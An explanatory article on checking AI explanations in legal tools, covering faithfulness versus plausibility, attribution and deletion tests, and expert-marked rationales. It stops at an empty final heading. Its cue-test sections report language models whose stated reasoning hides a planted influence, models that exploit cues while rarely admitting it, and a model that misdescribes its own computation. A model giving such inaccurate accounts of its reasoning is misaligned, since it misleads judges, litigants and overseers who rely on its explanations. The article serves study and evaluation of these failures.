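# How legal experts check whether an AI explanation is correct

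## What an AI explanation claims and what would make it correct

Legal decision-support systems are computer programs that help judges, lawyers and officials work through legal texts. Many also return an explanation, which is whatever the system offers as the reasons for its output, such as a few highlighted sentences, a list of words or a paragraph of argument. Anyone checking an explanation must first know what it claims, because "correct" can mean several things and each needs different evidence.

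A tool might predict whether the European Court of Human Rights will find that a state violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It takes the facts of an application and outputs a label, "violation" or "no violation", with a probability. In an invented case, the applicant has spent three years in pre-trial detention, which the national courts extended eleven times in almost identical words. Article 5(3) of the Convention entitles a detained person to trial within a reasonable time or to release pending trial, and the Court examines whether the national courts gave relevant and sufficient reasons for the detention. For this application, the tool outputs "violation, 87 per cent".

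The applicant is made up, but such tools exist. *Explainable NLLP* (Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues) surveys 40 papers on explanation in legal language processing, several of which deal with predicting that court's decisions. Most of the 40 concern sorting texts into classes, which includes both predicting outcomes and filing judgments by area of law. Other legal AI tools find relevant documents in a large collection (document review), identify the statute that applies to a set of facts, or draft legal analysis. Courts already use some of these tools. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes a German system, OLGA, that categorises cases and searches through thousands of them, and a Dutch pilot in which a large language model helps judges write criminal verdicts.

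### Highlights, term lists and written reasons

In the detention case, the tool might shade the paragraph that records the eleven extension orders. The shaded text is a rationale, the part of the input that a model or a person marks as the reason for an outcome. Some systems take the rationale from attention weights, the numbers inside a neural network that set how strongly each word affects the processing of the others. LIME, a widely used method, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many slightly altered copies of the text, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to those records to find the words that mattered most.

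Either way, a highlight amounts to the claim that the highlighted words influenced the output more than the rest, with no rule or argument attached. A lawyer who sees the paragraph about identical orders highlighted will think at once of "relevant and sufficient reasons", but the lawyer supplied that idea, and it makes the highlight look better than it is.

A term list gives single words or phrases, such as "extended", "remand" or "gravity of the charges", often with weights. It may concern one case or the model as a whole, and a reviewer has to know which. Resck and colleagues report that two studies in their survey took their lists directly from the weights of a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier. Such a list describes how the classifier behaves in general, so it can be accurate even if half of its terms never occur in the case file a lawyer is reviewing.

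Written reasons make far more claims, since they name a rule, pick out facts and connect the two. In Brazil's INACIA system, an example used by Metikoš and van Domselaar, a language model classifies cases as "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" or "inconclusive", then writes reasons for its choice. Such reasons can have little connection to the computation behind the result. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses a design in which a separate component generates the text after training on explanations that people wrote. That training rewards text that resembles human explanation, but does not guarantee that the text matches how the model reached its decision.

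### Three questions that "is it correct?" runs together

Someone who asks whether the tool's explanation is correct may want to know whether the outcome it predicts is right. For a decided case, they can check the prediction against the recorded result, but that record can mislead. Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024) complain in *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* that prediction research often reduces a case outcome to whether a party won. A party can lose on a procedural point, and that loss may not support the same result in a new case with similar facts that a court decides on its merits. If the Court rejects the detained applicant's complaint because he skipped a domestic remedy, and the dataset records "no violation", a tool that predicted a violation is marked wrong even though the Court never decided whether there was one.

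The person may instead be asking about faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation reflects what produced the model's output. The answer depends on the model's computation, and the law has no bearing on it.

Separately, an explanation is legally sound if the stated reasons would justify the outcome under the applicable law. Santosh and colleagues say that legal rules are roughly if-then in form, but that an exception, a conflicting superior rule or a distinguishable precedent can displace a rule that applies on its face. They also point to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, long popular in research on AI and law, which separates a claim, the facts it rests on, the warrant that links them, the authority behind the warrant, and possible rebuttals. In the detention case, the claim is that there was a violation, and the facts are three years of detention and eleven near-identical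 orders. The warrant is that continued detention needs relevant and sufficient reasons, and the authority is Article 5(3) and the Court's case law. A rebuttal might be that each order adopted a prosecutor's submission that did give individual reasons. Highlighted text supplies only the facts, so the reader has to find the other parts of the argument.

The three answers can vary almost independently. In the table below, the tool always predicts "violation", and only the cause of the prediction, the explanation and the Court's decision change.

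| What drove the prediction | What the explanation offers | What the Court decides | Outcome right? | Faithful? | Legally sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of detention and identical orders | The same | Violation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the prison, common in past violation cases | Length of detention and identical orders | Violation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Name of the prison | Name of the prison | Violation | Yes | Yes | No |
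| Length of detention and identical orders | The same | No violation, by four votes to three | No | Yes | Arguably |

The second row should worry a reviewer most. The outcome is right and the stated reasons are good law, so a lawyer who reads them will approve. But the tool reached that outcome for a bad reason, which the lawyer's review did not detect. For the same bad reason, it outputs "violation" again for the next applicant from the same prison, whose detention orders were careful and individual.

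A reviewer would probably reject the explanation in the third row as absurd, since no court finds a violation because of a prison's name. But it describes the model accurately, and it is the only explanation in the table that exposes a defect. If reviewers score explanations only for legal quality, they will mark this one down, and developers may replace it with one that sounds more respectable but is less accurate. The fourth row resembles a dissenting opinion, which gives competent reasons for a result the majority rejected.

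Resck and colleagues draw the same distinction between a "legal explanation" and a "model explanation", and note that a model's decision process may differ from a judge's even when the two reach the same decision. Many outcome classifiers differ from judges in this way by design. Santosh and colleagues observe that data-driven methods go straight from text to legal conclusion without explicit legal reasoning. If so, a written legal argument attached to such a classifier can be sound, but it cannot be a record of how the classifier reached its conclusion.

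### What a lawyer can settle by reading

A lawyer with the explanation, the case file and a law library can investigate two of the three questions. The lawyer can compare the outcome with the judgment or, if there is no judgment yet, with a professional forecast. Soundness takes more effort to check, because the lawyer has to check that the facts are in the file, that the authorities exist and support the point, and that no exception applies.

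Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only plausibility. People cannot tell whether an explanation reflects the model's process, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write down the right answers in advance and mark explanations against them. Jacovi and Goldberg would also keep human labels for the task out of faithfulness tests, since an explanation should be equally faithful whether the prediction is right or wrong, and using labels would bias the test towards what the model should have done.

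Plausibility also differs from legal soundness, although expert reviews easily confuse the two. A paragraph that cites an invented precedent may convince a tired judge but be found unsound once someone looks the precedent up. An expert who only skims an explanation can report whether it seems plausible, but has to check the cited sources before the verdict is evidence of soundness.

Jacovi and Goldberg give a warning example from criminal justice. A judge sees a model's prediction that a person will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would then be trusting something that played no part in the prediction.

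Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires running the model. For example, a tester could delete the paragraph about the eleven orders and see whether the model still outputs "violation", or change the prison's name and see whether the probability changes. Reading the explanation can at most raise a suspicion. Metikoš and van Domselaar mention the "Rashomon effect", in which the same opaque model yields several plausible explanations that contradict one another. A lawyer who receives two such explanations of one output knows that they cannot both be faithful, but not which to reject.

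The design of some systems avoids most of this difficulty. *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues, 2023) describes an explanation method built for the Dutch tax administration, whose software calculates interest on late tax from explicit if-then rules. When a taxpayer asks why she owes interest, staff can look up the rule that was applied, a link to the statute and the conditions her case met. The explanation comes from the same rules that made the decision, so a lawyer's main remaining task is to read those rules and check whether they state the statute correctly. However, the method uses a simplified graph of the rules, which omits some detail. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against trusting claims that a system is inherently interpretable without checking them, because people once said the same of attention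 weights and later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

A reviewer should ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which cases, rather than expect a plain yes. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will diverge from what the model did for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and propose assessing degrees of faithfulness for particular models and tasks, or for particular kinds of input. For the prediction tool, a usable finding would be that its highlights reflect what the model did well in detention cases but poorly in, for example, property cases.

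### Three levels of evaluation

Checks also differ in who takes part and what they do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels, which help in judging how much a given study can prove.

The most demanding level, application-grounded evaluation, has experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. Lawyers at the Court might sort incoming applications with the tool, some seeing its explanations and others not, while researchers count the wrong predictions each group catches. An important baseline is how well human-written explanations help other people do the same task.

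Human-grounded evaluation replaces the real task with a simpler one, often done by lay participants, who are cheaper and easier to find than experts. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, or say how the input would have to change to change the prediction. In forward simulation, they see the input and the explanation and must predict the model's output. Forward simulation comes closer to testing faithfulness than the other two tasks because participants' answers are compared with the model's output, whether or not the Court agreed with it.

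Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human participants. It uses a formal property, such as how few terms an explanation contains, as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or the property. Automatic faithfulness scores also need no human participants, but they measure something else.

Much expert review of legal explanations falls between these levels. A lawyer who rates a highlighted passage four out of five is a real expert, but rating highlights is not part of anyone's job at the Court. Even with qualified participants, the exercise resembles the simplified tasks more than the real one.

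Even at the top level, a trial in which lawyers catch more errors with explanations shows that the explanations help, but not whether they describe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights are wholly unfaithful to the model.

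### Why law asks for reasons, and what EU law requires

Courts had to give reasons for their decisions long before they used software. In *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*, Porębski writes that a statement of reasons informs the parties and, more importantly, lets other courts, including higher ones, assess the decision. Porębski adds that nobody can trace the neurobiological processes behind a judge's ruling, and that the law expects judges to at least declare their motives.

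One objection to requiring faithfulness is that judges need only declare their reasons, so a machine should not have to do more. Some scholars whom Resck and colleagues discuss hold that an explanation should justify the legal result and leave the algorithm's workings aside. This view is persuasive where a judge tests the tool's reasons against the file and then signs a judgment with reasons of her own, since the appeal court will review hers. It is much weaker where the judge relies on the prediction itself, as with a reoffending score, because the weight a score deserves depends on what produced it. A judge who states a ground must also expect parties to hold her to it in the next case, whereas an explanation generated after the prediction does not constrain the classifier's next output. Resck and colleagues want both a legal justification and an account of the model, partly because bias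 in the model shows up only in the latter.

In Europe, the core provision is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair trial, including the right to a reasoned judgment. As of late 2025, Metikoš and van Domselaar knew of no case law on what Article 6 means for AI in courts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation goes further for automated decisions. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind such a decision works, and said the right's main purpose is to let people contest the decision. The right applies only to solely automated decisions, so it would cover a "robot judge" but not the assistive tools that courts actually use.

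The EU AI Act fits those tools better. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include the administration of justice, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar read this right as extending to systems that help judges research and interpret the facts or the law. It would cover the prediction tool if judges used the tool to prepare their decisions.

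The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, and the Omnibus did not amend it or change its start date. This suggests that it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the right depends on the system being high-risk under Annex III, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear from the text whether a litigant can rely on Article 86 before then.

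Neither regulation specifies whether an explanation must be faithful or only plausible, and Metikoš and van Domselaar treat this as a question about the purpose of legal procedure. If the purpose is to let people contest decisions, faithfulness matters a good deal. They note that a litigant who doesn't know the system's real reasoning may concentrate on factors that hardly influenced the result. In the detention case, the government's lawyers could spend their whole reply defending the wording of eleven court orders when the name of the prison had determined the prediction.

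## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Faithfulness tests don't require a lawyer, so they should come before any expert review. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend establishing that an explanation is technically valid before running any study with users. If the highlights in the detention case had no effect on the prediction, a lawyer could spend an hour deciding whether they support finding a violation and learn nothing about the tool.

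### How attribution methods score words

An attribution method gives each token (a word or a piece of a word) a score for its influence on the output, and the software highlights the passages with the highest scores. Methods differ in how they estimate that influence.

LIME runs the classifier on altered copies of the text, fits a simple model to the results, and uses that model's weights as its scores. If copies without the word "extended" tend to get a lower probability of a violation, "extended" gets a positive weight. The weights describe the classifier's behaviour only on texts close to the original.

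Integrated gradients uses the network's internal calculations to score each token. It moves from a blank baseline to the real text in small steps, measures how sensitive the output is to each token at each step, and adds up the results. In *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, Belew (2025) applied the method to four language models that recognise sentences in which a court overrules earlier law. The models were about equally accurate, with F1 scores (a common accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1) between 0.962 and 0.970. But the average sum of the token scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.84 across the models, so a token score of 0.3 has no fixed meaning across models.

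Attention weights require no extra computation, because the model already produces them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts which statutes apply to a case. For each statute, the model gives every sentence a weight, and the sentences with the largest weights serve as the explanation. Later layers of the network process the weighted mixture, so a large weight does not guarantee a large effect on the result.

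Some methods find a rationale by learning a mask over the text. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested one such method, MaRC, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. MaRC gives each token a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the token and 0 replaces it with a blank. An optimiser adjusts the values until the kept text preserves the prediction and the discarded text no longer supports it. It also favours short rationales, and unbroken passages over scattered words.

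### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A tester can check any rationale, however it was produced, by deleting parts of the input. A good rationale scores high on two measures. Model sufficiency measures how well the model keeps its prediction when given only the rationale. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence drops when the tester removes only the rationale.

Write p(full) for the model's confidence in its original prediction given the whole text, p(rationale) for its confidence given the rationale alone, and p(rest) for its confidence given the text without the rationale. Namazov and colleagues use these definitions:

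Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(rationale))

Comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full) − p(rest))

The max(0, …) turns negative differences into zero. If the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text, the rationale gets the maximum sufficiency score, the same as if the confidence were equal.

These raw scores are hard to interpret, because a classifier outputs some probability even when it has nothing to read. The normalised versions use an empty input, with all the text masked, as a baseline. Write p(empty) for the model's confidence on that input, and S₀ for the sufficiency of the empty input, which is 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(empty)). Then:

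Normalised sufficiency = (Sufficiency − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

Normalised comprehensiveness = Comprehensiveness / (1 − S₀)

Suppose the tool highlights the paragraph about the eleven extension orders, and a tester runs the model four times. The numbers are invented.

| What the model receives | Confidence in "violation" |
|---|---|
| Full case file | 0.90 |
| Highlighted paragraph alone | 0.75 |
| File without the highlighted paragraph | 0.60 |
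| Empty input | 0.50 |

Sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.75) = 0.85, and S₀ is 1 − (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60. Normalised sufficiency is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.625. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

The full text raises the model's confidence by 0.40 over the empty input. The paragraph alone produces 0.25 of that rise (62.5 per cent), and removing the paragraph from the text eliminates 0.30 of it (75 per cent).

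The normalised scores become unstable when the baseline probability is close to the full-text probability. If a model trained mostly on violations gives "violation" a probability of 0.88 on an empty input and 0.90 on the full text, the divisor is 0.02, and a change of 0.01 in confidence moves a normalised score by 0.5. Testers should report the four probabilities along with the scores.

### What can distort a deletion score

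Longer rationales do better on both normalised scores. A highlight that covers the whole file gets a perfect 1 on each, although it explains nothing, and a method that highlights 500 words has a milder form of the same advantage over one that highlights 50. Testers should compare methods at equal length and include a random highlight of that length, because random highlights can score surprisingly well. In the experiment by Namazov and colleagues, randomly scored tokens reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.45.

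Repetition has the opposite effect and lowers comprehensiveness scores. If the file records the extension orders in both the procedural history and a summary of the appeals, deleting one passage leaves the model with the other, and comprehensiveness will be low even if the orders drove the prediction. Pawar and colleagues measured how often the model stopped predicting the statute when they removed the explanation sentences, and how often it still predicted the statute when given only those sentences. On Indian cases, the model dropped 43 per cent of its predictions in the first test and kept 70.9 per cent in the second. On European Court of Human Rights cases, it dropped 12.2 per cent and kept 90.2 per cent. The researchers suggest that the 12.2 per cent figure is probably low because the case descriptions are long and repetitive.

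Counting changed predictions is also cruder than measuring confidence. In the invented example, the model still predicts "violation" with a confidence of 0.60 without the highlighted paragraph, so counting changed predictions would class the paragraph as unnecessary. Normalised comprehensiveness, which is based on the drop in confidence, gives the paragraph a score of 0.75.

Learned masks also have an advantage, because MaRC optimises them for much the same properties that the two scores measure. The optimiser can achieve these properties with an odd set of fragments that happens to trigger the classifier. A high score for a learned mask is therefore weaker evidence than the same score for a method that did not optimise for the test.

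More seriously, deletion produces text unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained on full case files has never processed a blank page or a file cut to five-word fragments. When its confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the cause may be the missing evidence, or the model may be behaving erratically on damaged text. Normalisation doesn't help, because it relies on the empty input, which is the least like the training data.

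### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, in 2019 to deal with this problem. The tester scores every token in the training, validation and test texts, then masks the highest-scoring share, say 10 per cent, in all of them. The tester trains a new classifier on the masked texts, measures its accuracy, and repeats this with larger shares. Masked text is normal input for the new classifier, so if its accuracy still drops sharply, the masked tokens carried information that the remaining text could not replace. The tester also masks the same share for every explanation method, which removes the advantage of long rationales. Namazov and colleagues use ROAR for that reason.

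However, the retrained classifier is a different model. Suppose the original tool relies on the prison's name, and an attribution method correctly gives the name the highest score. After the tester masks the name everywhere, the new classifier may learn to use the town where the prison stands, in which case its accuracy will hardly fall. ROAR would then give a low score to an attribution that was right about the original model. ROAR also rates a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether the highlight in a particular case file is faithful.

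### When attribution methods disagree

Different attribution methods often highlight different words for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) named this the disagreement problem and found that data scientists who encountered it used improvised rules of thumb to choose between methods. In legal work, a vendor could abuse this by running four methods on the detention case and showing the judge whichever result most resembles Article 5(3).

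When explanation methods disagree, faithfulness tests do not reliably show which is better, because the tests can also give conflicting results. In the experiment by Namazov and colleagues, the learned mask came first on normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness, while plain attention weights did best under ROAR. A single faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another, and evaluators should record their choice of method and test before anyone sees the results.

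*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, a family of methods that includes integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at some basic tasks, including spotting features that a model should not be using. Highlights can still be useful, but a high attribution score for a word cannot by itself guarantee that changing the word will change the output in a particular way. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. A tester who suspects that the prison's name affects the output should replace it with twenty other names and record the probabilities.

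Stumpf and colleagues also suggest checking stability, which means that similar inputs with the same output should receive similar explanations. For example, correcting a typing error in the file should not move the highlight from the extension orders to the applicant's date of birth. This test takes little effort and can expose an unreliable method, but it cannot show that an explanation is faithful to the model, because a method that always highlights the first paragraph would also pass.

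### Planting a cue to test written reasons

Deletion tests suit highlights because the highlighted text is part of the model's input. Written reasons are part of its output, and deleting them can't change the prediction if the model wrote them afterwards. A tester can instead delete the facts they mention from the case file, but that only tests whether those facts mattered. It doesn't show whether the model used the stated rule or whether something the reasons omit had more influence.

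Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. A tester can alter this reasoning, for example by replacing it with an ellipsis, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the reasoning affected the answer. But the tester still can't tell whether the reasoning omits a decisive factor, because nobody has a list of the factors that influenced the answer.

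Researchers get around this by planting a factor themselves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
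4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

For the detention case, a tester might add a line to the file saying that a senior registry lawyer expects "no violation". Suppose the model switches from "violation" to "no violation" and writes three paragraphs on how thorough the national courts were. A lawyer might find those paragraphs persuasive, but the tester knows that the added line changed the outcome and that the paragraphs don't mention it.

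### What the cue tests found

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known study of this kind. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Anthropic's researchers added six types of cue to multiple-choice exam questions. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail are poor signs of faithfulness. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning (training by reward) led models to exploit cues more often, but they acknowledged doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

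Both models are now old, and later results vary widely. Young used 498 questions to test the same types of cue on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. One model's rate is therefore a poor guide to another's, so a buyer should ask for results on the exact model the tool uses.

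Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking text but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that short answers leave out most of the thinking text. Either way, a lawyer whose tool shows only the final answer will usually not see the acknowledgement.

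These percentages also depend on who or what decides whether a text "acknowledges" a cue. In related work, Young applied three automatic classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and obtained overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Keyword searches are especially rough because a text can mention a cue without mentioning any effect it had.

Legal tools often fetch documents themselves, and one of those documents may contain the cue. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 downloadable models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*. They gave the models contestable questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. They put the evidence in the user's message or in the output of a software tool that the model appeared to have called. The evidence was either a plain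 summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

When their answers followed the user's preference, all 15 models were less likely to say so in their reasoning if the evidence of that preference came through a tool rather than the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that their reasoning would be monitored changed it by at most 7 points. All the models also disclosed the preference's influence less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. These were opinion questions, so the size of the effect may differ in legal analysis. But an AI system that reads a whole case file gets most of its information through tools, so a cue test that only adds a remark to the user's question will probably make the system look more transparent than it is.

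### Is leaving out a cue the same as being unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava think that researchers read too much into these results. Any account in words compresses a vast computation, so an omission may mean only that the account is incomplete. They first reproduced the usual finding on three small models, where the standard test marked at least 80 per cent of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the reasoning that had failed, including one that trains the model to forget a single stated step and checks whether its answer changes. For one model, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the failed texts they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer, even though the texts did not mention the cue.

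They also asked for many answers to the same question. When the cue was the remark about a professor, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts nearly 90 per cent of the time. Extra attempts made little difference when the cue was hidden in metadata or in visual marks.

The objection is a good reason not to dismiss everything in a text that fails a cue test, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to rely on the text. A litigant receives one explanation, not 16, and an omission can mislead her whether researchers call the text unfaithful or incomplete. The prison's name in the detention case also resembles a hidden mark more than a professor's open recommendation, and the hidden cues were the ones that repeated attempts failed to reveal.

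Passing a cue test is also limited evidence, because the test covers only the influence that the tester planted. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with no planted cue. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it combined ordinary addition with a shortcut based on approximate sums. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. Because the answer was right and the description was coherent, researchers could find the mismatch only by examining the model's internal workings. Most legal reviewers cannot do that, but they can choose cues that match the risks in their field, such as the name of a prison, a law firm or a judge.

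### Faithful explanations of bad reasons

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still be legally worthless. Suppose the tool highlights only the prison's name. In another set of invented numbers, the model's confidence in "violation" is 0.90 on the full file, 0.88 on the name alone, 0.52 without the name and 0.50 on an empty input. Normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both 0.95, far higher than for the paragraph about the extension orders. Model sufficiency is high, but the explanation has no expert sufficiency, because a lawyer would not judge the name alone to be enough to conclude the outcome.

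Written reasons can also reflect the model faithfully without being legally sound. Barez and colleagues list soundness, which includes conformity with legal constraints, among the qualities they want in a model's reasoning, but concede that faithfulness does not strictly require it, because the model may itself reason badly. An explanation that reads "I followed the registry lawyer's view" passes the cue test, but no court could adopt it as a ground of judgment. A lawyer has to compare the stated reasons with something other than the model to find out whether they would justify the outcome.

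## Finding a standard when no correct explanation is on record

A decided case comes with an official outcome but no official list of the facts that justified it. Anyone checking whether a tool's reasons are correct must therefore choose a reference explanation to compare them with. Researchers have used passages marked by lawyers, the court's own references and citations, and artificial legal problems whose rules they wrote themselves.

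### Why one outcome can have several explanations

Two facts in the same file can each be enough to support the same conclusion. Suppose the file in the detention case also shows that the prosecutor did nothing for fourteen months. A lawyer could argue for a violation of Article 5(3) from either that inactivity or the eleven near-identical orders, so a tool that highlights the inactivity is not wrong just because a lawyer marked the orders. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021), a legal expert marked every relevant paragraph in 50 real human rights cases, then reported that parts of his selections would have been enough on their own to justify the applicants' allegations.

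Courts also leave reasons out. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes finds a violation of one article and declares it unnecessary to examine another, so the judgment never discusses facts that mattered only to the second complaint. Other influences on the outcome never appear in the judgment. Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021) removed judges' names from the Indian dataset described in *ILDC for CJPE* because legal experts told them that a judge's identity can strongly indicate the outcome.

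Even the statement of facts is not neutral. T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that court staff draft this section during the proceedings and do not finalise it before the decision. The Court sometimes emphasises particular facts to show that a case resembles or differs from an earlier one. Some facts may therefore stand out because of the outcome they are supposed to explain.

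Lawyers who agree on a case's result may still pick different facts to explain it. Five legal experts marked the same documents for Malik and colleagues, and each predicted the court's decision correctly in at least 89 per cent of them. Three gave full accounts that covered the legal provisions that applied and procedural matters such as a lower court's jurisdiction. These three differed mainly in how much factual background they included. The other two often marked only the minimum that led to the decision.

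### Passages marked by experts

The expert who worked for Chalkidis and colleagues read only the facts of each case. He decided which of four articles of the Convention the applicant should have relied on, then selected the paragraphs that clearly pointed to allegations under those articles. On average, he selected 36 per cent of the paragraphs.

His marks therefore show what supports an allegation, which requires less than a finding of violation. A paragraph in which an applicant says that police officers beat him supports an allegation of ill-treatment even if the Court later finds no proof. T.Y.S.S and colleagues reused the marks to evaluate models that predict violations, assuming that the same passages matter for both. The 50 cases were also fairly easy, because the researchers chose files of moderate length and articles whose application depends heavily on the facts. A tool will probably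 do worse on a typical case.

The Indian set has 56 documents from the Supreme Court of India. Malik and colleagues deleted the decision from the end of each one. The five experts, a law professor and his students, then separately predicted the decision, marked the sentences that explained their prediction, and ranked those sentences. Sentences that led directly to the decision got rank 1, and essential background facts got rank 4 or lower.

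Because the experts explained their own predictions, they also explained the wrong ones. The least accurate expert was wrong on six of the 56 documents, and that expert's marks on those six justify a result that the court rejected. A tester who reuses the set should remove such marks or score them separately.

The documents also omit only the decision, so they still contain the court's discussion of arguments and precedents. Most of the models did best when they read only the last 512 tokens, where that discussion usually appears. A tool can therefore match the experts by finding the passage where the court explains its reasoning. That is useful for searching judgments, but it is weak evidence of how well a tool would work from the facts of an undecided case.

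Expert marks are expensive. Namazov and colleagues had experts review passages from only ten cases and put the cost at thousands of euros. Their reviewers needed roughly an hour per decision during training. At that pace, five experts would need a combined 280 hours to each review 56 documents. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024) introduced a larger set, PredEx, an Indian collection whose test portion has 3,044 cases with expert explanations. The original 56 documents are still in use, however. *Vichara* (2026), which presents a system for predicting and explaining Indian appeal judgments, reports results on both sets.

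### Scoring the overlap

Experts mark two paragraphs in one case and fifteen in another, so a fixed cut-off such as "the model's top five" would be unfair to the tool in some cases and generous in others. Precision@Oracle adapts the cut-off to each case. If the expert marked k paragraphs, the tester takes the k paragraphs that the model scored highest:

Precision@Oracle = (expert-marked paragraphs among the model's top k) / k

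The measure has this name because k comes from the answer key, as if an oracle had revealed it. Chalkidis and colleagues call the same measure R-precision.

Suppose the detention file has 20 paragraphs and the expert marks numbers 3, 7, 8 and 15. The model's four highest-scoring paragraphs are 7, 8, 2 and 11. The expert marked two of those four, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

Whether 0.5 is good depends on how much the expert marked. Picking four of the 20 paragraphs at random would score 4/20 = 0.2 on average. If the expert had marked ten paragraphs, 0.5 would be no better than chance. On the 50 human rights cases, T.Y.S.S and colleagues obtained 0.37 for random selection and 0.39 for the highlights of an ordinary classifier that predicted the alleged articles. The standard error was about 0.03, so chance could explain the difference. Chalkidis and colleagues did better with models that select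 paragraphs as part of making the prediction. The best scored 0.54, against 0.35 for random selection.

The score also counts a good reason as a mistake if the expert marked a different one. If the model's top paragraphs describe the prosecutor's inactivity and the expert marked only the orders, the model gets zero. All marked paragraphs count equally, so finding the eleven orders adds no more to the score than finding the date of arrest. Since the tester supplies k, the score doesn't measure whether the tool highlights too much, and a tool that shades half the file can score as well as one that shades four paragraphs.

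Other overlap measures can give very different scores for the same highlights. Malik and colleagues used several measures to compare the sentences their model selected with those each expert selected. One divides the shared text by the smaller of the two selections, and on this measure the model scored as high as 0.83. Jaccard similarity divides the shared text by all the text that either selected, and on this measure no score exceeded 0.34. If an expert marks 10 sentences and a tool marks 40, with 8 in common, the first measure gives 8/10 = 0.8, while Jaccard similarity gives 8/42 = 0.19. A buyer who saw only the 0.8 would think the tool agrees with the expert, although the expert left 32 of the tool's 40 sentences unmarked.

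### The court's own references

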